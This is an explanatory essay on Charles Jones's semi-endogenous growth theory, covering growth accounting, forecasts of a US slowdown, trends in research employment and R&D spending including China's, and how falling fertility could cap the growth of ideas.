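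The share of people in work is also unlikely to add much while the baby boomers are retiring. The allocation of talent is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much talent is still wasted. Jones concedes that each of the measurements could be misleading. If young people now learn in school what their grandparents learned on the job, total time spent learning may not have risen since 1900. Research intensity might not be rising either if economists measured it correctly. In that case, less of past growth was temporary than the accounting implies.

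If the accounting is right, the long-run rate follows by subtraction. Take away human capital, employment and better allocation, and growth falls from 2.0 to 1.0 percent. Take away rising research intensity as well, and all that remains is

γ × n = 1/3 × 1 percent = 0.33 percent a year

which Jones rounds to 0.3.

Growth can be steady even when it comes mostly from temporary sources. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* explains that growth can stay constant above its long-run rate for as long as schooling and research intensity rise at a constant pace, so a straight trend line doesn't prove that an economy is on its long-run path. This explanation works well for the decades since 1950. It is less satisfying for the whole period since 1870, because different temporary sources would have had to replace one another at roughly the right times. The trend is less straight than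 it looks, though. Fernald and Jones report average growth of 1.76 percent a year before 1929 and 2.23 percent from then until 2007. An optimist can still reply that a country that has kept finding temporary sources of growth for 150 years may well find another.

### How long would the slowdown take?

Human capital, employment and allocation affect income directly, so each stops adding to growth as soon as it stops rising. Research intensity works through the stock of ideas, and the growth of ideas declines only gradually after research effort slows. Jones derives a formula for the time it takes to get halfway from an initial growth rate g₀ to the long-run rate g*:

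years to halfway = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / (β × g*)

The adjustment is faster when β is high, because each new idea then makes the next one much harder to find. The table shows his results for a long-run rate of 1 percent, assuming the research share stays fixed.

| β | Starting from 2 percent | Starting from 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
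| 3 (whole US economy) | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

With a β of 3, then, growth falls from 2 to 1.5 percent in 14 years. But this is not how long the slowdown in the accounting would take. If β is 3, ideas can grow by 1 percent a year in the long run only if research effort grows by 3 percent a year for ever (or by more, if researchers duplicate each other's work). The accounting describes a different situation, in which research effort has been growing by 3 percent a year and slows to 1 percent when research intensity levels off. Ideas start out growing by 1 percent a year and end up at a third of a percent. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

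ln(1.333 / 1) / (3 × 0.00333) = about 29 years

The same model gives the whole path:

| Years after research intensity levels off | Growth of ideas per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 percent |
| 10 | 0.84 percent |
| 29 | 0.67 percent |
| 50 | 0.56 percent |
| 100 | 0.44 percent |

Even after a century, growth is still some way above its long-run rate. After 50 years, new ideas have raised income by 43 percent, compared with 65 percent if they had kept growing by 1 percent a year, so people are about 13 percent poorer. The end of the direct sources reduces income far more, since an economy that grows by 1 percent a year instead of 2 is 39 percent poorer after 50 years. For anyone alive today, the levelling-off of schooling, employment and allocation therefore matters more than the slow decline in the growth of ideas, although that decline is why Jones's long-run number is so low.

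The estimate of 29 years for growth to get halfway to its long-run rate also depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were ½ and β were 1.5, the long-run rate would be the same, but getting halfway there would take 58 years.

Both calculations assume that β never changes, which Fernald and Jones see no strong reason to expect. They argue that the past difficulty of finding ideas may be a poor guide to the future, because discovery could become easier beyond some point, come in waves after inventions like electricity, or run out. They do not say when the long run will arrive.

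### Economists who expect a slowdown for other reasons

Several economists have forecast slower US growth without relying on semi-endogenous theory. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, blamed "headwinds" such as ageing and debt. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels built their projection from data on 65 industries, and Fernald relied on demography and past productivity. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, used only the shape of the productivity trend. He argues that TFP rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, so its growth rate falls. The table gives their central forecasts for growth of output per person.

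| Forecast | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon | long term, from 2012 | half of 1.9 percent, or less |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels | 2012–2022 | about 1.0 percent |
| Fernald | 7 to 10 years after 2016 | 0.9 percent |
| Philippon | 2020–2060 | about 1.2 percent |

Gordon's forecast does not depend on his view that computers and the internet have changed life less than electricity and indoor plumbing did. He assumed that innovation would continue at the pace of the two decades before 2007, and got his low number by subtracting the effects of six headwinds: demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and consumer and government debt. His most quoted figure, growth below 0.5 percent a year, refers to consumption per person among the bottom 99 percent of the income distribution. Rising inequality can lower that figure without slowing the growth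 of average income, so it is not comparable with Jones's 0.3 percent.

In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), Gordon compared quarters with identical unemployment rates and found that GDP growth had fallen from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–2016. Slower productivity growth accounted for only half of the fall.

Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels project GDP growth of 1.75 percent a year, within a range of 1.56 to 2.20, compared with 2.38 percent in 1990–2012. They attribute the slowdown mainly to education levels no longer rising. Lindsey converts their central figure to about 1.0 percent per person. In the same volume, Fernald and two co-authors expected GDP to grow by 2.1 percent a year, or about 1.4 percent per person.

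By 2016, Fernald had lowered his forecast. He divides the postwar period into exceptional and ordinary spells. Output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year in 1948–1973 and 2.5 percent in 1995–2004, but by only 1.3 percent in 1973–1995 and 1.1 percent in 2004–2015. Gordon takes essentially the same view in his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Fernald's best guess was that the ordinary spell would continue:

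- Output per hour, adjusted for workers' education and experience, grows by 0.86 percent a year, as in 1973–1995.
- Education and experience add 0.20 percent, less than half as much as in 1973–1995.
- Total hours grow by 0.55 percent, which brings GDP growth to 1.6 percent.
- The population grows by about 0.75 percent, which leaves just under 0.9 percent per person.

When he instead averaged over many past periods, including the computer boom around 2000, the forecast for GDP growth rose to 2.0 percent. He also cites a statistical estimate that average productivity growth over a ten-year period could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 3¼ percent.

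Gordon, Jorgenson and Fernald all forecast growth of roughly 1 percent per person, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely on the same two facts, that schooling has levelled off and that the baby boomers are retiring. They also assume that technology will keep improving at about the same rate as in some past period. If their forecasts proved right, that would support the part of Jones's accounting that deals with schooling and employment, but it would not show that ideas are running into diminishing returns. Showing that would take a longer period, because growth in Jones's model keeps falling after the baby boomers have retired, while these forecasters give no reason why it should.

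Philippon expects the growth rate to keep falling. In his data, US total factor productivity (TFP) starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by about 0.0245 every year, which is 2.45 percent growth at first. After 40 years TFP has doubled, so the same increase is only about 1.2 percent, and by 2060 it would be 0.65 percent. Percentage growth tends towards zero, but living standards still rise by larger absolute amounts each year because firms add capital as technology improves.

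To test the idea, he fitted a straight line and a constant-percentage growth curve to TFP from 1947 to 1983, then used each to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. The line was much more accurate than the curve, which predicted far too much growth. In data for 23 countries since 1890, ten-year forecasts that assumed constant percentage growth had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than forecasts that assumed growth by constant amounts. If the population stays constant, he projects that US GDP in 2060 will be 1.59 times its 2020 level, compared with 2.0 times if TFP grows exponentially.

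In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) repeated the comparison with data up to 2022. They began with a strong presumption in favour of exponential growth and updated it with each year's data. By 2022, almost all the probability had moved to growth by constant amounts. Their model allows the yearly amount to change, and that amount rose sharply around the 1930s. A later version of the paper limits the main claim to the United States and calls growth there "conditionally additive".

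A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, relays the objection that the original paper's straight line may fit better because of how each model treats random shocks, and that exponential growth fits better over longer periods in a fair comparison. The first point still has some force against the 2026 test, whose main version pairs constant increases with shocks of constant absolute size, and percentage growth with percentage shocks. It has less force against the forecast for 1984–2019, where the exponential curve missed by far more than ordinary fluctuations would explain. Over longer periods, Philippon finds that the yearly increase jumped at least three times, in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930, so a straight line can describe the decades between jumps but cannot predict the next one.

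Constant yearly increases are also hard to reconcile with the history of research. If β were 1, a constant research effort would produce the constant increases that Philippon sees. Jones and colleagues infer a β close to 1, but they work from TFP alone and leave out the number of researchers, which they consider badly measured. If effective research has grown several-fold, the yearly increases should have grown too, unless β is well above 1. So either most of the additional research effort was wasted or mismeasured, or ideas have become harder to find at roughly the rate Charles Jones estimates.

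Philippon's linear productivity trend also includes growth from the temporary sources in the accounting. The TFP series he prefers counts gains from education as part of productivity, and he warns that growth could be slower if the educational gains of the twentieth century cannot be repeated. The same applies to gains from better use of talent. He cites the research behind Jones's 0.3 points as explaining 20 to 40 percent of labour productivity growth, a larger share than Jones gives it. If those gains are over, his yearly increase of 0.0245 is too high for the future, and growth would fall faster than he forecasts.

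## Is the growth of human research effort levelling off?

In Jones's accounting, research effort grew by 3 percent a year, and 2 of those 3 percentage points came from a rising share of workers in research. The growth of ideas starts to decline slowly only when that share stops rising. Counts of researchers should therefore show whether the decline has begun.

In 2021, Jones looked at counts of research employment from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles the standard international research statistics. The table shows how fast research employment grew each year.

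| Region | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 percent (1981–2003) | 2.1 percent (2003–2018) |
| OECD countries | 4.1 percent (1981–2003) | 2.8 percent (2003–2018) |
| OECD, China and Russia | 3.2 percent (1991–2003) | 3.0 percent (2003–2018) |

Growth in research effort slowed by 38 percent in the United States and 32 percent in the OECD. In his 2023 paper, which uses slightly different dates, Jones reports the sharpest drop for Japan, from 3.3 to 0.5 percent a year. Growth in fifteen European Union countries slowed only from 3.7 to 3.1 percent.

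The number of researchers is still growing by 2.8 percent a year, fast enough to double in 25 years, so it has not levelled off. But if research effort grew a third more slowly for ever, growth in ideas would eventually slow by a third too.

Jones suggests that slower growth in research may help explain why productivity has grown so slowly since about 2003. TFP growth in US private business fell from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent in 2003–2022. The timing fits, but with a β of 3, slower research growth explains only about 0.2 points of this 0.5-point decline. Cutting research growth from 4.1 to 2.8 percent eventually lowers the growth of ideas from about 1.4 to 0.9 percent, but only half of that drop happens in the first 19 years.

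Adding China and Russia almost removes the slowdown, but the comparison is imperfect because the figures for the larger group start ten years later and Russian research employment was shrinking in the 1990s, which lowers the early growth rate. Jones concentrates on the United States and the OECD because he does not know how much weight Chinese research should get. Still, the larger group's 3.0 percent growth rate matches the rate in his accounting. If all those researchers count equally, the slowdown in ideas had not started by 2018.

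### What do the newest figures show?

The number of researchers has not levelled off. According to the OECD (2026), researchers made up 0.8 percent of employment in the average member country in 2015 and 1.1 percent in 2024, so their share grew by about 3.6 percent a year. Both shares are rounded, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.9 percent, but even the low end is above the 2 percent in Jones's accounting. The average gives small and large countries equal weight, although the OECD reports that weighted averages show the same trends where it can calculate them.

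Spending on research and development (R&D) is growing too. OECD's *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026) reports that members' spending grew by 2.6 percent after inflation in both 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it grew by 3.4 percent in the United States and more than 5 percent in Japan and Korea, but only 0.4 percent in the European Union. ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports that China's spending has grown by more than 12 percent a year after inflation since 2004, over three times the American rate.

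The next table gives 2024 spending figures from *Discovery* (2026), part of a statistical series by the National Science Board, the governing board of the US National Science Foundation.

| Region | R&D spending (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,028 | 2.7 percent |
| United States | 1,009 | 3.4 percent |
| European Union | 612 | 2.1 percent |
| Japan | 234 | 3.6 percent |
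| South Korea | 162 | 5.1 percent |

China's narrow lead depends on how statisticians convert yuan into dollars. The table adjusts for China's lower prices using the general price level, because nobody has a good price index for research. OECD statisticians calculate that Chinese spending was 102 percent of American spending at 2024 price ratios, 90 to 95 percent at 2020 ratios and about 50 percent at market exchange rates. The figure at market exchange rates was only 8 percent in 2004, so Chinese spending has risen sharply relative to American spending by any method.

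One series does look like a plateau, with R&D in the OECD as a whole staying at 2.7 percent of GDP since 2020. Researchers' pay tends to rise with everyone else's. If it keeps up with output per worker, a country that spends a constant share of its income on research can hire only a constant share of its workforce as researchers. Research effort then grows only as fast as the workforce, which is the condition for Jones's slowdown. The 2.6 percent growth in real spending also overstates the growth in effort, because part of it pays for higher salaries.

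The spending share and the headcounts are consistent if most of the increase in headcount came before 2020, or if spending per researcher has grown more slowly than incomes. Four years that include a pandemic and a burst of inflation are too few to show that the spending share has reached a ceiling. Korea spends 5.1 percent of GDP on research and Israel 6.8 percent, so 2.7 percent is hardly a natural limit. China's share is still rising and reached 2.8 percent in 2025 (Qi 2026, *China Opens Lab Doors to Shared Global R&D*).

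The most worrying recent figures are for government research budgets, which fell by 4.1 percent after inflation across the OECD in 2024. They fell by over 5 percent in the nine countries that had reported for 2025, including a 7.9 percent drop in the United States. Total research spending kept growing in 2024 because businesses do 73 percent of the research. But companies are a poor substitute for some government funding, such as funding for basic research. The US federal government funded 40 percent of the country's basic research in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026).

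American research employment may already be falling. The United States lost 20,000 scientific research jobs in 2025, according to Gresser (2026). NCSES (2026), the US government's statistical office for science, found that research in civilian federal facilities fell by 14 percent in the 2025 budget year, while research in Defense Department facilities rose by 16 percent. Secret military research adds little to the stock of ideas that everyone can use, at least for some years, so this shift could slow the growth of that stock more than the totals suggest. So far the cuts have lasted a year or two and affected a minority of the world's research. If they continued for a decade, or if companies also made cuts, the American figures would fit Jones's premise much better.

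### Who counts as a researcher?

Official statistics define researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products or methods, or who manage such projects. The definition that Our World in Data reproduces also includes master's and doctoral students who do research. Statisticians count researchers in full-time equivalents, so a professor who splits her time equally between teaching and research counts as half a researcher. They survey organisations known to do R&D and look for new ones, so they can easily miss small or occasional innovators.

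The definition of R&D probably excludes a good deal of useful invention. Software developers and other computing professionals rose from 2.0 to 3.1 percent of employment in the average OECD country between 2017 and 2024. Some of them are counted in the research statistics, but a programmer who rewrites a hospital's booking system may raise productivity without doing any work that would be classed as R&D in a survey.

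If uncounted work of this kind has grown faster than official research, the slowdown after 2003 was smaller than the official counts show, but β must also be higher than those counts imply.

China's figures need the most care. Japan's science ministry warns that China's counts of researchers up to 2008 did not follow the Frascati Manual, the OECD's rules for such statistics (MEXT, 2023). Jones's later period runs from 2003 to 2018, so his growth rate for the larger group combines counts made under two definitions. The rate would understate the growth of research if the definition became narrower after 2008, and overstate it if the definition became broader.

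Measures of research effort also depend on whether they count only researchers or all R&D staff, including technicians and support staff. For 2009, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Full-time Equivalent of R&D Personnel (2009)* gives 2.29 million R&D staff, of whom 1.15 million were researchers. Researchers are now 42 percent of China's R&D staff, compared with an average of 68 percent in the OECD and the European Union. China's R&D workforce therefore looks about 1.6 times as large relative to those of rich countries when all R&D staff are counted as when only researchers are.

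Even the narrower count has grown fast. A series on the data site DBnomics shows 872,000 full-time-equivalent researchers in Chinese businesses in 2012 and 1.78 million in 2023, an increase of 6.7 percent a year. The pace doubled from about 5 percent a year before 2019 to about 10 percent afterwards. Only the acceleration depends on data that international statisticians doubted. In its *Information note on R&D data on China* (2023), the OECD said it was withholding Chinese business data from 2020 onwards until it had resolved several questions. It has since released researcher counts for those years, which the data company CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development* carries up to 2022.

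### Does Chinese research move the frontier?

If a Chinese engineer works out how to build a jet engine that an American company has made for years, China gets richer but the frontier doesn't advance. A forecast of frontier growth should therefore exclude that engineer's work but fully count a colleague's invention of a better battery. No statistical office separates the two kinds of work, so the evidence has to come from the results of research.

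Chinese authors wrote 31 percent of the world's scientific articles in 2024, according to the National Science Board, compared with 12 percent for Americans and 7 percent for Indians. Raw counts overstate the research output of countries with many weak or fraudulent papers, and the board cites reports that the output of "paper mills", businesses that sell authorship of fake articles, doubles every year and a half. The board therefore also reports the share of each country's articles that are among the 1 percent most cited in their field. For 2022 this share was 1.7 percent for the United States and 1.3 percent for China, where it has risen every year since 2006. China publishes so many more articles that it probably still has about twice as many highly cited ones as the United States.

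Other measures are consistent with this. ITIF (2026) reports that China produced over 35 percent of the papers in top-tier journals in 2022, up from almost none in 1980, while the American share had fallen to about 25 percent. Chinese researchers lead in engineering, physical sciences and materials, but not yet in biomedical research.

Citations can mislead if Chinese scientists mostly cite each other. The news site Science Japan reports that the domestic share of citations to China's top papers rose from 41 to 67 percent in ten years, while the equivalent share for the United States fell from 33 to 23 percent. But a country that writes more of the world's papers will naturally supply more of the citations. China's domestic share is about 2.2 times its share of world articles, and America's is about 1.9 times, so most of the difference between the two countries may reflect how many papers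 each publishes.

The frontier countries still have to learn about Chinese ideas before they can use them, but the share of Chinese scientists' articles with foreign co-authors fell from 22 percent in 2018 to 16 percent in 2024. Patent data are also less encouraging than data on papers. Chinese inventors received the most international patents in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology in 2024, but in many such fields a larger share of American patents than of Chinese ones become highly cited.

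Chinese research should clearly be given some weight by now, but counting each Chinese researcher the same as an American one is probably too generous, and would have been far too generous in 2003. When a researcher moves from copying to inventing, the world's frontier research grows without any change in the number of researchers. Effective research may therefore have grown faster since 2003 than the 3.0 percent in Jones's table, and it can keep doing so until most Chinese research is at the frontier.

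### How many potential researchers are missing?

When Jones wrote in 2021, the world had more than 7 billion people and fewer than 10 million full-time-equivalent researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about 1 billion people. China and India each have at least that many, and until recently almost no one in either country had the education or equipment to work on new technology.

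China has already used part of this reserve of potential researchers. Most of the rest is in developing countries outside the OECD and China, which have roughly two thirds of the world's people but account for only about $0.4 trillion of the $3.8 trillion the world spends on R&D. Scientists, engineers and computing professionals make up about 7 percent of employment in the OECD but less than 2 percent in India and Indonesia.

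Jones imagines the number of researchers rising threefold, as if China and India joined the rich countries on equal terms, or sevenfold, as if everyone did. With a γ (the degree of increasing returns) of one third, the effect on long-run income per person is

3^(1/3) = 1.44 and 7^(1/3) = 1.91

He then assumes that half of the gain arrives within a century. Income would be 22 or 46 percent higher by then, which would add 0.2 or 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. If the whole gain arrived within the century, it would add about 0.4 or 0.65 points.

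New researchers from poor countries may be more able than this calculation assumes. Ekerdt and Wu infer that the most able people in the United States become researchers first, but in countries where few people have had the chance to do research, many of the most able have yet to become researchers.

Rich countries have also wasted talent. Jones cites patent-based estimates by the economist Jean-Félix Brouillette that women made up 4 percent of American inventors in 1976 and 12 percent in 2020. At that rate, it would take another two centuries for women to make up half. Brouillette calculates that removing the barriers women face could raise US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century.

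A rough check gives a smaller number. If women became inventors as often as men do now, and no men left, there would be 1.76 times as many inventors. With a γ of one third, this would eventually raise income by 21 percent, or 0.2 percentage points a year over a century, but only if the other research countries did the same. Women who replaced less able male inventors would also add to income, even if the total number of inventors stayed constant.

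Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three other economists studied how Americans become inventors. Jones reports that, in their 2019 results, children who have contact with inventors and inventive careers are much more likely to become inventors. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this contact, even when they do equally well in mathematics at school. The economists call those who might have become inventors "lost Einsteins". Jones does not estimate this group's effect on growth, and adding such an estimate to Brouillette's would count many of the same girls twice.

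Immigration lets some people use abilities that would go to waste at home. According to the National Science Board, 46 percent of American scientists and engineers with doctorates in 2023 were born abroad, and about three quarters of foreign students who earn such doctorates are still in the country five years later. But the number of foreign students in these subjects at American universities fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because 24 percent fewer were taking master's degrees. The world's research suffers only if those who stay at home or go to Canada instead end up with worse laboratories or in other jobs.

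### Would the reserve prevent a slowdown?

Research growth in new countries would delay part of the slowdown. If growth drops from 2 to 0.3 percent a year, as in Jones, the loss is 1.7 points, and the 0.2 to 0.4 points from new countries would replace at most a quarter of that. Adding all of Brouillette's 0.3 points would bring growth to about 1 percent a year, half the historical rate.

A faster expansion of research effort could make ideas grow faster. To keep the stock of ideas growing by 1 percent a year, as in the accounting for the period since 1950, research effort must keep growing by 3 percent a year. Starting from 10 million researchers, that requires about 44 million after 50 years. If the world then has 4 billion workers, 1.1 percent of them would be researchers, the same share as in the average OECD country today. This is ambitious, since the whole world would have to reach the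 current rich-country level in half a century, but China has shown that one very large country can expand its research workforce quickly.

After a century, the same path requires about 190 million researchers, or nearly 5 percent of 4 billion workers. Scientists, engineers and computing professionals together make up a share of workers in rich countries today that is not much larger, and most of them do no research. So the path becomes harder to believe well before research reaches any absolute limit.

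Ideas cannot plausibly replace the other sources of past growth. If schooling, employment and better use of talent in jobs outside research stopped contributing, ideas would have to grow by 2 percent a year to maintain the past growth rate, which would require research effort to grow by 6 percent a year. The number of researchers would then reach 180 million after 50 years and 3.4 billion after a century, leaving few people for other work.

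The headcounts therefore do not support a forecast that the growth of ideas is about to collapse. If research keeps spreading and the new researchers work at the frontier, Jones's own model more naturally implies growth of around 1 percent a year over the next few decades than 0.3 percent. But the pool of potential researchers is finite, and it will not keep growing forever, because birth rates have fallen in China and India too.

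## What happens to growth if population stops growing or shrinks?

Jones's 0.3 percent growth rate assumes that the labour force keeps growing by 1 percent a year, which looks optimistic at current birth rates. Without population growth, his formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero. Income would still rise without limit, though ever more slowly, if the number of researchers stayed constant, but it would approach a ceiling if that number shrank at a steady rate.

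### When will population stop growing?

The United Nations (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth up to the peak would average less than 0.4 percent a year. The UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report in October 2026, although a new edition had been due that July.

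The next edition of the UN's projections may well be lower. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, notes that China's population is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. In the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and then falls by about 0.5 percent a year, to 7.0 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie does not expect a revision that large, but *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) extends current trends and arrives at almost the same peak, about 9 billion in 2056.

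Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick start from the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population constant without migration. The world needs about 2.2, because more people die young in poor countries and some countries have more boys than girls. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, a news summary of their paper, the UN puts world fertility at 2.23 in 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick adjust this for recent birth registrations in countries such as Egypt and Mexico and get 2.19 at most. They concede that the difference between 2.19 and the replacement rate of 2.20 is within measurement error. The figures for some middle-income countries are more surprising, such as 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia in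 2025.

The Congressional Budget Office projects that the US population will rise from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056 and then start to shrink. It expects deaths to exceed births from 2030, so all growth after that would come from immigration, which would average 1.2 million people a year from 2037. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that deaths will first exceed births in the mid-2030s. The budget office projects that the number of Americans aged 25 to 54, the ages at which people are most likely to work, will peak in 2042.

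Immigration can keep one country's population growing for a long time. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) counts 21 countries that had low fertility and more deaths than births in 2000–25, and in six of them immigration prevented a population decline. But immigration adds to the world's stock of ideas only to the extent that migrants get more research done in their new country than they would have at home.

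### Will birth rates recover?

Projections for the next century depend on whether fertility returns to replacement level. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, think it probably won't. They rely on cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. The total fertility rate falls when women postpone births and recovers when they have those children later, which can look like a revival even if nobody has a larger family.

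Cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 of the countries with good records, and it has not since returned to 2.1 in any of them. The blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026) quotes this result and the same researchers' review of government policies. Even when Romania banned abortion and severely limited contraception, births rose only briefly and cohort fertility did not change. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) reports that the number of countries with policies to raise the birth rate still grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015.

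Fertility has not recovered in 24 countries, which is good evidence about the next few decades but weaker evidence about 2200. Most of these countries have had low fertility for only a generation or two, and they share much of their culture and economic history. Groups with large families might also become a larger share of the population. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where fertility has been above seven children per woman. Such groups would reverse the trend only if enough of their children wanted large families too, and birth rates have been falling in many high-fertility groups.

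A constant population is a special case because it requires fertility to settle almost exactly at replacement. According to *Long-term population projections* (2024), the level at which population could settle also depends on when fertility starts to rise again. If that recovery began a century later, the population would stabilise at a much smaller size.

Geruso and Spears calculate that with a fertility rate of 1.5, the average in the 115 richest countries, each generation is 44 percent smaller than its grandparents' generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, that is a decline of about 1 percent a year. Moldova has shrunk at roughly this rate since 2000, although emigration accounts for much of its decline.

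### A constant number of researchers

In Jones's equation for the growth rate of ideas, R^λ × A^(−β), a constant number of researchers R means that only the stock of ideas A changes. Every 1 percent added to the stock makes the next percentage gain β percent harder, so the growth rate g falls at the rate βg. Starting from an initial rate g₀, growth after t years is

g = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

With a β of 3 and ideas growing by 1 percent a year at first, growth falls to 0.5 percent after 33 years and 0.25 percent after 100. The stock of ideas itself is

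A = A₀ × (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

which has no upper limit. It doubles in 233 years, but the next doubling takes almost 1,900. With a β of 1, which gives Philippon's straight line, the stock would double in the first century.

### A shrinking number of researchers

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η (eta). Solving the same equation with a shrinking R gives

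A = A₀ × [1 + (βg₀ / λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero and the stock of ideas approaches

A₀ × (1 + βg₀ / λη)^(1/β)

There is a ceiling because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of research at today's level. So if researchers do not duplicate each other's work (a λ of 1), the ceiling is the level that a constant number of researchers would reach in 100 years. For a β of 3, that is about 1.6 times today's level. Jones also tries a β of 2 with a λ of ¾, which gives a ceiling of 1.9 times today's level.

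When β is 0, as in fully endogenous growth, the formula becomes A₀ × e^(g₀/η), or 2.7 times today's level. Growth therefore still stops under this rival theory if the population keeps shrinking, because research effort falls toward zero. Economists who disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find should still agree that growth driven by human researchers would eventually stop if the number of researchers kept falling.

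The next table compares four paths. All have a β of 3, a λ of 1 and ideas that initially grow by 1 percent a year. The last two columns show income per person as a multiple of today's, counting only the contribution of ideas.

| Change in researchers per year | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Income after 100 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 percent | 0.56 percent | 0.44 percent | 1.83 | none |
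| 0 | 0.40 percent | 0.25 percent | 1.59 | none |
| −0.5 percent | 0.33 percent | 0.18 percent | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| −1 percent | 0.28 percent | 0.13 percent | 1.43 | 1.59 |

After a century, people in the constant population are only about 11 percent richer than people in the one that shrinks by 1 percent a year. Income approaches a ceiling only in the shrinking population, but this difference takes several centuries to matter much. Over the next hundred years, it matters more that research effort stops growing. It grew by 3 percent a year in Jones's accounting, and if it continued at that pace, ideas would raise income 2.7-fold over the century.

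Half of the distance to the ceiling takes 49 years if the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year and 86 years if it falls by half a percent. (Jones prints a range of 85 to 133 years for the 1 percent case, but his formula gives those figures for a decline of half a percent.)

A smaller population would also have more machines, buildings and land per person, and some economists have built models in which this alone keeps income growing. Jones finds that implausible for machines and buildings because they wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, so the amount per person can keep rising only if the population shrinks faster than that. Land and minerals do not wear out in the same way, but he doubts that a person alone on earth who owned all of it would have an extremely high income.

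Knowledge may also be lost, which the model assumes never happens. If people forgot it at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population would eventually fall. Tasmania is a partial precedent, since its stock of technology declined over thousands of years. The economist Michael Kremer, who discussed the case in 1993, thought such losses were probably of little importance for the world as a whole. A society with libraries and computers is also less vulnerable to them.

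### Can the best policy come too late?

Jones then drops the fixed birth rate and lets families choose how many children to have. He asks what a government should do if they choose so few that the population shrinks. Parents in his model enjoy having descendants but don't consider the ideas their children might have. Since everyone can use those ideas, people have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this by subsidising births.

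The value of the correction depends on what Jones calls knowledge per person, the ratio A^β / N^λ, where N is the population. The growth rate of ideas is 1 divided by this ratio, so a ratio of 100 means 1 percent growth and a ratio of 1,000 means 0.1 percent. An additional person noticeably speeds up progress when the ratio is low, but when it is very high, the few people alive can add almost nothing to the huge stock of ideas they have inherited. The ideas of additional children are then worth next to nothing, so a government that takes them into account wants about as many births as the parents do.

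The population shrinks while knowledge slowly accumulates, so the ratio of knowledge to population rises every year. Jones works through an example in which the population falls by 0.5 percent a year, β is 2 and λ is ¾. If the government adopts the best policy early enough, population growth settles permanently at 1.16 percent a year and income growth at 0.43 percent. If it waits until the growth of ideas has dropped below about 0.1 percent a year, the best policy still encourages births for a time, but the population eventually shrinks anyway and income levels off. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book on population decline. By the time the best policy calls for a shrinking population, income can rise by only another 31 percent.

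Starting from 1 percent growth in ideas, Jones's equations take about 240 years to reach the point of no return, by which time the population has fallen by 70 percent. In the good outcome, people would spend 46 percent of their time producing and raising children, compared with one eighth in the shrinking population, and Jones doesn't explain how a subsidy would persuade them to. Even a small rise in the birth rate would probably be hard to achieve, given the 24 countries where cohort fertility has not recovered.

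The result also depends on how people value consumption relative to having descendants. In one variant, additional consumption loses value faster as people get richer, and the Empty Planet becomes the best long-run outcome from any starting point, unless γ is much larger than Jones believes. He presents all this as a neglected possibility that deserves attention and says it is not a forecast.

### Could fewer people do more research?

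Samuel Kortum, whose 1997 model belongs to the same family as Jones's, discussed the paper at a Hoover Institution conference. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Kortum (2022) accepts that lasting growth probably needs a growing population, but he thinks the world barely uses the talent it already has. Using more of it would raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Such level effects, he writes, "push the problem further into the future".

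If the number of researchers triples, as in Jones's calculation for China and India, before it starts to fall by 1 percent a year, the formula with a β of 3 raises the ceiling from 1.6 to about 2.2 times today's income. A sevenfold increase, with the whole world doing research at the rate of rich countries, raises it to 2.8 times. Kortum therefore has a strong case for the next century or two, but he recognises that the ceiling remains.

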